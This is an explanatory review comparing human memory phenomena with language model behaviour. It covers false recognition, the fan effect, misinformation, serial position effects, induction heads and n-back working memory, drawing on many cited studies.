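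The rate of false alarms in such a system depends heavily on its similarity threshold, which the researchers choose. In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), one memory system accepted about 21% of the lures at its threshold, and the rates of two such systems differed almost threefold. A match with the human rate therefore means little. Lures score higher than unrelated words across a wide range of thresholds, which is more informative. Ordinary language models tested in the same study accepted no lures.

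The most direct comparison uses hybrid language models, which combine attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested two such models using only attention or only the recurrent state to answer. With attention alone, both models correctly said that "sleep" was not on the list. With the recurrent state alone, they often said it was, but they rarely accepted neutral words that were also absent.

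The recurrent state also led to a different kind of error. After a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", the model answered "yes" to "sunlight", which combines parts of both words. The state seems to keep the list's topic and some parts of its words, but not which words were on it. This is good evidence that DRM errors in models depend on losing the exact words. It also means results from models with full access to the text may not carry over to systems that store summaries or embeddings.

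### The fan effect

"Sunlight" is wrong even though both of its parts were there. Psychologists have studied a similar problem with whole facts since 1974, when John Anderson discovered the fan effect. Suppose that someone studies these four facts:

- The lawyer is in the park.
- The lawyer is in the bank.
- The lawyer is in the school.
- The nurse is in the hotel.

The fan of a person or place is the number of studied facts that include it. For example, a lawyer who appears in three facts has a fan of 3, and a nurse who appears in one has a fan of 1. People take longer to answer "Is the lawyer in the park?" than "Is the nurse in the hotel?" They also take longer to reject false combinations, such as the lawyer in the hotel, when the fan is high.

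Most of the human evidence concerns response times, which have no obvious equivalent in a language model. Cao and colleagues looked at accuracy instead. Some human experiments also measure accuracy, by limiting how long people have to answer, but their results differ. In one, accuracy rose more slowly with time when the fan was higher, but eventually reached the same level. In another, it rose more slowly and the final level was also lower.

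In the main experiment, Cao and colleagues compared two lists of 32 facts, one with a fan of 1 throughout and the other with a fan of 2. Accuracy fell from 99.1% with a fan of 1 to 91.5% with a fan of 2, or from less than one error in a 64-question test to between five and six. Both lists had the same number of facts, so the difference can't come from having more to remember.

Their much longer test used a single growing context and invented names for objects and places, and raised the fan in seven steps from 1 to 20. Five repetitions gave 9,800 questions in total. The model accepted between 97.0% and 98.8% of the studied facts at every fan level, but its false alarm rate rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

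### Two theories of why fan causes errors

This pattern matters because theories of human memory disagree about what fan does. ACT-R, a computational theory of cognition that Anderson developed, explains the fan effect by spreading activation. A question about the lawyer sends activation to every fact about the lawyer, and each fact gets less if there are more of them. The formula for the strength of each link is:

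S = S_max − ln(fan)

S_max is the strength of a link when the fan is 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. The link's strength falls below S_max by 0.69 at a fan of 2 and by 3.00 at a fan of 20. The fact's total activation is its base level plus a weighted sum of these link strengths, so a studied fact becomes harder to retrieve as the fan grows. We expect people or models that work this way to miss more studied facts at larger fans.

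Global matching predicts a different problem. Suppose that a test pair gets 1 point for each studied fact that matches it completely and 0.125 for each fact that shares only the person or only the place. (Half the content earns less than half the points because many of these theories give extra weight to close matches.) If every person and place has the same fan, the totals are:

| Fan | Studied pair | New combination |
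|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 5.75 | 5.00 |

The real pair always scores higher, but the false pair becomes more familiar as the fan grows. A subject who says "old" to anything scoring above 0.7 would judge both pairs correctly at a fan of 2 but accept both at a fan of 4. If the scores were noisy, false alarms would rise gradually instead of jumping, and hits would stay high throughout.

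Cao and colleagues' results look much more like this than like a loss of the studied facts. Their log-odds scores show that "old" became the more probable answer for many of the false pairs as the fan increased. The researchers attribute the errors mainly to the growing familiarity of these pairs.

They also say that the pattern aligns closely with ACT-R, which is harder to accept. ACT-R's formula weakens the studied facts, yet the model went on recognising them almost perfectly. ACT-R could still fit if those facts had more activation than they needed to be recognised. People may also reject "the lawyer is in the hotel" by recalling where the lawyer really was, which a high fan would make harder. Global matching explains both halves of the result without an extra assumption.

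These results don't cleanly test either theory, because the number of facts grew along with fan. With 20 objects and 20 places at each level, a fan of 1 gave 20 facts and a fan of 20 gave 400. The longer context may itself have caused false alarms. The main experiment avoided this problem by keeping the list at 32.

Something other than fan seems to have contributed to the errors. The model accepted 16.9% of the false pairs even at a fan of 1, whereas its 99.1% accuracy at the same fan in the main experiment means that it accepted at most 1.8% there. The invented names, the longer context or both must have made the task harder even when fan could have no effect.

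The model's d′ also did not fall steadily from one fan level to the next, as it should if each additional fact made old and new pairs harder to tell apart. Based on the reported rates, it was between 2.8 and 3.2 at the lowest fan and between 1.8 and 2.2 at the highest. So the model did become worse at the task overall, rather than just more willing to say "old", but the size of the fan effect at any one level is uncertain.

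### Longer lists, repeated facts and nonsense words

Cao and colleagues used the same facts about people and places to test three other effects. They report that recognition declined when they lengthened the list from 32 facts to 40, and they count this as a similarity with people. However, in their own review of the human research, they say that list length has little or no effect on recognition once experimenters control for delay and attention. They note that by this standard, a decline in a model would be a difference from people. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and lengthening the list by only a quarter provides little evidence either way.

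To test for the list-strength effect, they presented one fact two or five times and the others once. Strengthening some items makes people worse at freely recalling the rest, but not at recognising them. Repeating one fact didn't affect the model's recognition of the others either. This match is not very informative, because four extra copies of one fact make little difference to a list of 32, and the model was already close to perfect. A stronger manipulation could make the test valuable, because early global-matching theories had trouble explaining why repetition doesn't harm recognition in people. In those theories, the extra copies should add to the total match for every test item.

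The model differed more clearly from people when tested on nonsense words. The researchers replaced the words for people, places or both with random strings of the same length, so that "library" might become "s3mc01m". People recognise pairs of real words better than pairs of invented ones, with more hits and fewer false alarms, but the change did little to worsen the model's performance. This may be because a string like "s3mc01m" is easy to match exactly and resembles nothing else on the list. However, the long fan experiment also used invented material and still produced false alarms, which suggests that this advantage has limits. Cao and colleagues found no human-like effect of an item's position in the list either.

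### Familiarity from training

The fan of the lawyer comes entirely from the study list, but a model also has expectations from its training. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) tested whether these have a similar effect. They gave models a list containing half the members of a category, such as birds, and measured the probability of the answers "present" and "absent" for every member. They then compared the probabilities with human ratings of how typical each member is (people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin).

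When Mistral and SOLAR correctly judged that a bird was absent from a list, they gave "absent" a lower probability the more typical the bird was. A robin missing from a list of birds therefore works like a mild critical lure. Typicality had no such effect for birds that were on the list. Roberts and colleagues compare this to looking for a card in a deck. Once you have found the card, you have no doubt that it is there, but if you haven't, you may have overlooked it, and an ordinary card is easier to overlook than a strange one.

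A second experiment used Anderson's design, with 26 facts about people and places. Each person or place appeared in one to three facts, a number called its fan. For false pairings, both models gave "absent" a lower probability when the person had a higher fan. The place's fan had a weaker effect in the same direction in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. Fan had no significant effect on studied facts in either model. In people, a higher fan slows responses to both studied facts and false pairings.

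Encouragingly, both Cao and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues find that overlap affects the judgement of new items but barely affects that of studied ones. But the evidence from Roberts and colleagues is fairly thin. Their first experiment covered six models and found a significant effect in only two, Mistral and SOLAR. SOLAR was built from Mistral, so the two results are not independent. The researchers also excluded low-probability answers, using cut-offs that they chose after looking at the data and that differed between models. They acknowledge that the effects may be too weak to cause actual errors.

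### Can later misinformation change what a model reports?

DRM lists and shared facts cause errors without anyone saying anything false. In the misinformation effect, which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus made famous, people see an event, receive a misleading account of it, and later misremember what they saw. *False memories to fake news* (2026) mentions the classic example of people remembering a stop sign as a yield sign. DRM results can't replace a test of the misinformation effect. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* reports that the two kinds of error are unrelated in people, so someone who accepts many lures is no more likely to accept a false detail about an event.

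No published study appears to have run Loftus's procedure on language models themselves. Work such as *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) is about chatbots that distort the memories of human witnesses.

The closest test of models is in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023). Researchers put false statements such as "Water itself is highly toxic" into the prompts of ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca, then asked related questions. Accuracy fell significantly on both direct questions ("Is water poisonous?") and more loosely related ones. It fell further when the statement came from a more credible source. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) similarly measures whether models keep to the correct answer they learned in training when the prompt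 contradicts it.

These experiments put a claim in the context window that contradicts what the model's weights encode. In Loftus's procedure, the experimenter presents both the event and the misleading account, and the subject has to report the event. A model that calls water poisonous after reading that it is may just be accepting the prompt's premise, as it would with fiction. Its answer doesn't suggest that it has confused two sources.

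False information can also get into a chatbot's external store. In *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023), researchers combined each of 15 false claims, such as one about UFOs at Area 51, with each of 10 personal statements of the kind the chatbot tended to save. In 114 of the 150 combinations, the resulting memory contained the false claim. This is a weakness in a system that relies on stored memories, but there was no earlier, accurate memory for the claim to distort.

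A closer equivalent would give a model a story with a stop sign, then a summary that mentions a yield sign, and ask which sign was in the original story. If the model can still read both texts, a wrong answer would show that it confused the two sources, not that it lost the original. Capuano and colleagues came close to this design with their false statements about Montse and Jordi, but the model had to judge those statements rather than accept them as true.

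## Does recall depend on where an item stood in a list?

People recall the first and last items of a list better than the ones in the middle. Language models can show the same pattern when they retrieve a fact from a long text, although it is very weak in some recent models. In people, recalling one item also tends to bring its neighbours to mind. Models show a similar effect, which researchers have traced to particular parts of the network.

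### Position effects in people

Psychologists call better recall of the first items the primacy effect and better recall of the last items the recency effect. Together they make a graph of recall against position U-shaped. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) gives a standard explanation, which is that people process early items more deeply and still have the last ones in short-term memory.

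List position also affects the order of recall. In free recall, after recalling one word, people are more likely to recall a word that was close to it on the list than a distant one. This is the contiguity effect. People also tend to move forwards rather than backwards. For example, someone who has studied the list coat, spoon, river, candle, horse and just recalled "river" is more likely to recall "candle" next than "spoon".

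Psychologists describe each step by its lag, the distance between the two words on the list. Going from "river" to "candle" is a lag of +1, and going from "river" to "coat" is a lag of −2. For each lag, they divide the number of steps people made by the number they could have made, leaving out words already recalled. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) shows the resulting curve for 171 people. It falls gradually on both sides of zero and is higher on the forward side. People with the best recall had a sharper curve and a stronger forward preference.

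### Early evidence of a U-shaped curve in models

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, made position effects in language models widely known. The researchers moved the relevant information to different places in a long input and found that models often did worst when it was in the middle. They thought this might be surprising, because attention can in principle retrieve any token equally well.

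Later that year, Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to a human list experiment. Janik gave the model GPT-J up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and "Ann has a bike", then a few words about drinking coffee and going for a walk, and then a sentence to complete, such as "Paul has a". Janik counted the answer as correct if "guitar" was the most probable noun, and tested each position 150 times with shuffled names and objects.

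GPT-J's recall was U-shaped. Making the list longer had little effect on recall of the first two or three facts or the last one or two, so the losses were in the middle. Janik also tested the Pythia family, a set of models that differ mainly in size. All of them showed primacy, but only some showed recency, and the smallest had no recency effect.

The recency effect was also easy to disrupt. When the text after the list gave the occupations of the same people, GPT-J recalled fewer of the original facts and lost its advantage for the last ones. Text of similar length that just repeated "Humpty Dumpty" had much less effect. Psychologists likewise attribute most human forgetting to interference from other memories rather than to the passage of time.

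Unlike people, GPT-J did very badly when the question came immediately after the list, and it improved as Janik added filler, up to about ten repetitions of "Humpty Dumpty". People find the last items easiest to recall when asked straight away.

### Do newer models still lose the middle?

Researchers soon found that training could reduce the problem. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a version of Mistral-7B trained on questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more short passages that could be anywhere in the text. After training, the model lost much less information from the middle of the text.

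The U shape did not appear consistently in longer texts either. *HELMET* (2024) tested models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and they generally did best with text near the end. In long inputs, they often found a fact in the middle more easily than one at the start.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They put a short relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's context window. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When the input filled no more than half the window, all six were less accurate when the passage was in the middle than when it was at the start or end. Beyond that, accuracy for the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy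 for the end remained higher.

Suppose a model scores 90% for facts at the start of its input, 70% for the middle and 85% for the end. If a longer input lowers the score for the start to 70%, the middle is no longer worse than the start, but only because the start has become worse. Earlier studies that found a U-shaped curve used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, and one that found no such curve used about 100,000.

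*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. The researchers used 500 questions per language. Each question came with 20 documents, and they put the one containing the answer in each of five positions. They also ran a multiple-choice test in which the correct answer was always A, always B, always C or always D. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy differed between the best and worst positions, for English questions that the models answered without reasoning first.

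| Model | Finding the answer in 20 documents | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

In the document test, position barely affected the larger models' scores. A gap of 2.1 points between the best and worst of five scores is about ten questions out of 500. If one answer in ten changed at random between positions, we would expect a gap of slightly more than two points. The English results for the larger models are therefore compatible with no position effect.

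The effect hasn't disappeared everywhere, since both DeepSeek models had gaps of more than six points in Arabic. Twenty documents fill only a small part of a modern context window, so the test can't show whether these models lose information in much longer texts. In a review of earlier work, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) concludes that the shape and size of the effect depend on the model, the length of the input and the task. Cao and colleagues, for example, found no human-like position effect in their recognition tests.

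### Preferring a position is different from remembering it

The multiple-choice gaps in the table are mostly larger than the document gaps, and they don't shrink steadily with model size. Qwen3-235B has a gap of 12.1 points, nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B. When Li and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the gap for Qwen3-235B fell to 2.7 points.

Several models tend to choose the first or last option in a multiple-choice question, which *SCOPE* (2025) compares to the serial position effect in human memory. But a multiple-choice question doesn't test whether the model can recall the options. A model that often picks A may be able to repeat all four perfectly.

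The same distinction matters for *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4-e4b. Each prompt contained two documents that recommended different things, such as the project management methods "Agile" and "Waterfall", and the model had to choose one. Fitch measured the log-odds of the two words, using 13 word pairs and ten versions of the prompt.

A model may be biased toward the word "Waterfall" itself, so Fitch tested every pair in four arrangements, swapping both the order of the documents and which word each recommended. To isolate the effect of order, Fitch compared a word's average score when it came first with its average when it came second. Any general bias toward the word affects both averages equally and cancels out.

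Gemma favoured the first document in all ten conditions, but to different degrees. Moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied the odds that Gemma favoured it by 1.4 in the weakest condition and by 5.9 in the strongest. The effect was strongest when the documents had neutral labels and identical wording apart from the recommended word. It was generally smaller with varied wording or labels such as "Official Guideline", though the design doesn't fully separate the effect of wording from differences in how the conditions were balanced.

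The way a source was presented mattered more than order when the two competed directly. Describing a document as a new team update, for example, changed the odds about eightfold, compared with 1.7-fold for order. Fitch concludes that nobody should quote the size of the position effect from a single prompt.

The preference for the first document is a real bias, but it isn't a primacy effect in recall, because this experiment measures which of two conflicting sources a model follows. Both recommendations are in the context window, neither is the correct answer, and the model never has to report what the documents contained. With only two positions, the experiment also can't test whether models recall items in the middle less well.

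### Where position effects come from

Janik argued that models learn the U-shaped curve from human writing. People may arrange their texts to suit their own memories, and a model trained on those texts could pick up the pattern. One piece of evidence is that the smallest Pythia model has no recency effect, even though it represents position the same way the larger ones do. Another is that GPT-J did better when filler followed the list, whereas a built-in preference for nearby text should have made it do worse.

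These arguments are limited because a built-in preference might improve recall only once a model is large enough to use it. They also address only recency. The primacy effect appeared in Pythia models of every size, as we would expect if the architecture contributed to it.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the effect of position comes from a model's architecture. It analyses transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and finds that the start and end of the input influence the output more than the middle does, even before training. The middle became relatively weaker during the first 100 training steps. The paper calls the problem a structural inevitability, but it measures influence rather than recall. One hundred steps is also a very small part of training. The small gaps that Li and colleagues found suggest that a fully trained model can largely overcome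 its starting bias.

In a second paper called *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested both explanations by training models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Since the models weren't trained on human writing, they couldn't have learned the effects from it. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and another was to recall only the last one to seven words.

Models trained to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly. They tended to start with the first word and continue in order, so the primacy effect appeared in where recall began rather than in accuracy. Models trained to recall the last few words showed a recency effect. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks developed a U-shaped accuracy curve. A larger Llama model trained on both still recalled almost everything, but started from either end of the list.

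The second task rewarded models for recalling recent words, which explains the recency effect. Primacy is harder to explain, because recalling the whole list gives every position equal importance. Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on the whole-list task. A recurrent network, which reads one word after another, showed strong primacy, while T5, which can use the words on both sides when it reads the list, showed none. The researchers conclude that primacy comes from combining the task with one-way reading, in which a model can use earlier words to process later ones but not the reverse.

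Attention sinks are parts of a network that direct most of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. In the same study, disrupting these sinks removed the primacy effect and made models worse at recalling the whole list, but not at recalling the last few words. Position effects can also occur without attention. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* reports primacy and recency effects in Mamba, a model that uses a recurrent state instead.

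The training experiments show that a U-shaped curve can arise without human writing, though human writing may still contribute to the curve in ordinary models. Salvatore and colleagues think that training on ordinary text also rewards a mixture of recent and distant recall. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't show how much of each kind of recall ordinary text requires.

### How an induction head finds the next word

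An attention head is one of the many units in a transformer that decide which earlier tokens to use. Some of them, called induction heads, help the model continue a sequence it has seen before. Suppose that the input is:

light, cat, table, water, light, cat

After the second "cat", an induction head makes "table" more likely. In one version of the process:

1. When the model reads "table", an earlier attention head records there that the previous word was "cat".
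2. At the second "cat", the induction head searches for a place with that record and finds "table".
3. It copies "table" forward, which raises its probability as the next word.

A second version gets the same result by finding the position of the earlier "cat" and then moving to the next position. Both versions require only a repeated word, not any knowledge of cats or tables.

### The comparison with a theory of human recall

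Ji-An and colleagues argue that the second version resembles the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, an influential theory of human memory. According to CMR, people associate each word with a mental context that changes gradually as they study the list. Recalling a word brings back its context, which then acts as a cue for other words with similar contexts. The theory describes the change with this equation:

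new context = ρ × old context + β × input from the current word

The number β controls how much the current word changes the context, and ρ keeps the total strength constant. If β is 1, the old context disappears at every step and recall follows the list exactly. If β is 0.7 and the words are unrelated, ρ is about 0.71. A word then contributes 0.7 to the context when it appears, 0.5 one word later and 0.36 two words later. Neighbouring words therefore have similar contexts, which explains contiguity. Each word also enters the contexts of later words but not earlier ones, which explains the forward preference.

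Ji-An and colleagues gave models a random sequence twice and measured how strongly each attention head responded to words near the earlier copy of the current word. In GPT-2, induction heads responded more strongly to words closer to that copy, and more strongly to words after it than before it, much like the human curve. They then fitted CMR to the heads of 12 models. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable values.

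However, these are raw attention scores, which the network converts into shares of attention using an exponential function. A score that is 3 points higher gets about 20 times as much attention. A gradual curve in the scores can therefore become a sharp peak in the shares, so the model's answers may not resemble human recall even though the scores do.

Ji-An and colleagues found that disabling the 10% of heads that best matched CMR reduced most models' ability to use earlier text to predict later words more than disabling random heads did. They caution that other heads may compensate for the missing ones, and that the removed heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to CMR.

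### How the pattern develops in training

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) followed the pattern through training. They trained small and medium versions of GPT-2 on ordinary text and tested them at different stages. Each test showed the model 500 common tokens in random order, then repeated the middle one. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token that had originally followed the middle one rose about tenfold.

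In the small model trained on Wikipedia articles, 4 heads met the researchers' criterion for induction heads before training, and 20 did after 4,000 steps. Attention in these heads declined gradually in the forward direction but not backward. For most heads, the decline had a time constant of two to four tokens, so the extra attention fell to about 37% of its starting value over that distance. Human contiguity effects extend over much longer periods, even hundreds of seconds.

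Mistry and colleagues then removed the heads with the highest induction scores, about 5% of the total. The preference for the next token disappeared. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

### One repeated word among 500

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test with larger models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested a base version of each model and a version further trained to follow instructions. The prompt contained no instructions, only 500 common English words in random order, followed by the 251st word again. They then measured the probability that each model assigned to every word on the list as the next word.

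If "blue" were the repeated word, a model might favour "sky" wherever "sky" was on the list. Bajaj and colleagues therefore shuffled the list in 5,000 different ways, so that each word appeared at many distances from the repeated one, and averaged the results. The averaged probabilities were nearly flat across most of the list.

The main exception was the word immediately after the first appearance of the repeated word. Probability peaked clearly at this word in both versions of Qwen and Gemma and in the instruction-trained Mistral. The base version of Mistral tended to give the repeated word again instead, and Llama's probabilities were almost flat. Llama, Mistral and Gemma also slightly favoured words near the end of the list.

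Bajaj and colleagues disabled heads in order of their induction scores, and separately disabled randomly chosen heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability of the next word on the list.

| Model | Before removal* | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
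| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-trained | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-trained | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

*For the instruction-trained models, these figures are with one random head removed.

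Removing induction heads greatly reduced the peak wherever there was one. Removing random heads usually raised it, perhaps because some of those heads normally work against copying the next word. But in base Gemma, even removing random heads lowered the probability from 7.13% to 0.48%, so most of the drop from removing induction heads can't be specific to them.

The peaks are also small in absolute terms. If a model divided its probability equally among the 500 words, each would get 0.2%. Base Qwen's peak, at the next word, was only 0.17%. The test therefore measures a slight preference in a model that was mostly not continuing the list.

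Llama's result depended heavily on the prompt. In another experiment, Bajaj and colleagues showed models examples of 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and then gave them a new list to copy. After recalling one letter, the instruction-trained Llama went on to the next with a probability of .98. So its nearly flat curve in the 500-word test doesn't mean it can't recall words in order.

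Removing 50 induction heads reduced this figure to .28, while removing 50 random heads left it at .90. For the instruction-trained Qwen, the figure was 0 after removing induction heads and 1.00 after removing random heads. With 100 heads removed, Qwen's figure was lower for random heads (0) than for induction heads (.25). Induction heads matter for copying a list, but removing enough heads of any kind can damage the model.

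After recalling a word from a list, people are most likely to recall the next word. The previous word is second most likely, followed by the words two places after and two places before. The models' predictions peak sharply at the next word, with almost no increase for other nearby words. This pattern is closer to reciting a list in order than to free recall. The tasks also differed, because people receive instructions and produce a series of words, while the models received no instructions and predicted only one word. Bajaj and colleagues therefore describe the peak as a feature of transformers rather than a copy of human memory.

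### People and GPT-2 reading the same passage again

Induction heads also make models much better than people at predicting repeated text. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people short passages from spoken stories, one word every 400 milliseconds. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row. At certain points, the display stopped and people predicted the next word with the previous ten words in view.

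People improved modestly each time they saw a passage. GPT-2 was about as accurate as people the first time, but almost perfect from the second time on. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy on individual words fell from .87 to .24 and then to .05. Part of this fall may be due to the model's near-perfect scores, which leave little variation to correlate with human accuracy, but the difference in average accuracy is clear.

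Vaidya and colleagues found many induction heads from the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers onwards. They then used a power-law curve, like the one that describes human forgetting, to change the attention scores in one layer so that distant words had less influence. They fitted the strength of this recency bias to human answers for one passage and tested it on the other four.

The change in layer 6 raised the correlation with people by about 0.2 on repeated passages and lowered it by only 0.03 on first readings. But it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, by more than 40%. Changing layer 9 gave the largest improvement on repeated passages and raised perplexity by only about 15%.

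The recency bias made GPT-2 somewhat more human-like whichever layer the researchers changed, even layers before the induction heads. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network may also help GPT-2 remember repeated text, or that changes in earlier layers may affect the input to the induction heads.

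## Do models have a limited working memory?

Working memory is the ability to hold a little information in mind and use it, as when you work out a tip in your head. A language model doesn't have to hold earlier text in mind, because the text stays in its context window. Yet some models fail working-memory tests in ways that look human. Researchers disagree about whether these failures come from a memory limit, a misunderstanding of the task, or confusion between old and new information.

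### The n-back task

In the n-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each letter matches the one n places earlier. Suppose that the letters are k, t, k, k, t. The correct answers depend on n:

| Letter | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | – | – | – |
| t | no | – | – |
| k | no | match | – |
| k | match | no | match |
| t | no | no | match |

A person has to remember the last n letters in order and update that list each time a new one appears. In the 2-back version, the fourth letter is what psychologists call a lure, because it matches the letter just before it but not the one two places back.

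Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave this task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. For each n from 1 to 3, the model received 50 sequences of 24 letters, one letter per message, with eight matches in each sequence. It had to answer "m" for a match and "–" otherwise.

ChatGPT's d′ fell as n increased, and at 3-back it was around 1. Gong and colleagues had chosen a d′ of 1 as the sign that a model had reached its capacity, so they put ChatGPT's at about three. Human performance also drops sharply at 3-back. The limit remained when they told the model whether its last answer was right, or asked it to think step by step. They suggested that ChatGPT's working memory might share some low-level mechanisms with human working memory. GPT-4 did far better, but testing it beyond 3-back was too expensive.

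The figure of three depends on using a d′ of 1 as the threshold, which a subject would meet by accepting 69% of the matches and 31% of the other letters. A stricter threshold would have given ChatGPT a smaller estimated capacity for the same answers. The falling scores also don't show why the model failed.

### Which task were the models doing?

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) used the same sequences but a different answer format. The model had to name the letter it was comparing, as in "k and t are different". This shows which letter the model retrieved, which an answer of "m" or "–" does not. Before each test, the model read instructions and a worked example of 24 letters. The table shows how often it named the correct letter.

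| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 100% | 14% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

When Qwen 1.5 14B was given 2-back instructions, it almost always named the letter just before the current one, which is the correct answer for 1-back. Hu and Lewis point out that we would think a person who did this had misunderstood the task.

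Gemma 2 27B gave mostly 2-back answers at the start of the 2-back sequences, but about halfway through, 1-back answers became more common. Hu and Lewis suspected that early errors were influencing later answers, so they wrote the first part of the model's answers themselves. The more 1-back answers they included, the more Gemma gave afterward, even though the instructions and the worked example still called for 2-back or 3-back. Correct answers had a weaker influence.

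GPT-3.5 Turbo is in the same middle group, so its low average could come from shifting to an easier task partway through rather than from a limit on how many letters it can hold.

### Comparing the probabilities of rival answers

Hu and Lewis also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answers to each task. They wrote three complete sets of answers to a sequence, one correct for 1-back, one for 2-back and one for 3-back. They gave the model instructions for one task and measured the average log probability of the letters named in each set. After k, t, k, for example, the correct letter is "k" for 2-back and "t" for 1-back.

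With 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B gave the 1-back answers the highest probability, even after a worked example. Gemma 2 27B favoured the 1-back answers when given only the instructions, but the 2-back answers when also given the example. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the 2-back answers from the instructions alone. The pattern for 3-back was similar.

This isn't a pure measure of understanding, because each set includes its own earlier answers and a model may continue their pattern. But all three sets contain a pattern, so pattern continuation can't by itself explain why the models ranked them differently.

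Hu and Lewis also gave models the kind of practice human volunteers get, with four-letter sequences and feedback after each attempt. Qwen 1.5 14B failed to get two sequences in a row right within ten attempts. Replacing the long worked example with practice lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on 3-back from 93% to 62%.

### What a comprehension check can and can't settle

A low score reflects memory only if the subject was doing the memory task. Researchers therefore need to check comprehension in the difficult condition, since every model in the table would have passed a check on 1-back. A good check uses items for which different rules give different answers and scores the responses against each rule. Scoring each position in the sequence separately also reveals drift that an average would hide.

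*Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such a check on Qwen2.5 models. The models saw an X in one cell of a grid and judged whether it had been in the same cell n steps earlier. The probabilities of their answers fitted 1-back best, even when the instructions were for 2-back or 3-back.

They also checked whether the models could read a single grid. The text-only model named the right cell in 80.5% of 3×3 grids and 55% of 7×7 grids, yet it generally did better at n-back on larger grids. Gong and colleagues had found the same advantage in ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues attribute much of it to larger grids having fewer lures, because the X returns to a recent cell less often when there are more cells.

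However, a model that fails the check may still have understood the task. A person who can't keep up with 3-back may switch to an easier comparison. Hu and Lewis found that even their weakest models improved greatly when they had to recite the last n letters before each answer. Either of two things could have helped: the instruction to recite explains the task in more detail, and the recitation repeats the letters right before the answer.

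The dispute is partly about what working memory includes. Gong and colleagues draw on a theory that the human limit comes from controlling attention despite distraction, rather than from storage. If that is right, Gemma's failure to stick to the 2-back task may be a kind of working-memory failure.

### The decline that remains

Even Llama 3.1 70B got worse as n increased. At 10-back, it named the correct letter 57% of the time and correctly answered "identical" or "different" 72% of the time. Hu and Lewis then gave it a worked example of every level from 1-back up to the one they were testing. Its 10-back scores rose to 72% for the letter and 84.75% for the final answer. Always answering "different" would score 67% on the final answer, so letter accuracy is more informative.

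Llama seems to have understood the task. Up to 9-back, it assigned the highest probability to the answers for the correct n, and less to answers for values of n further from it. Better explanations therefore recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

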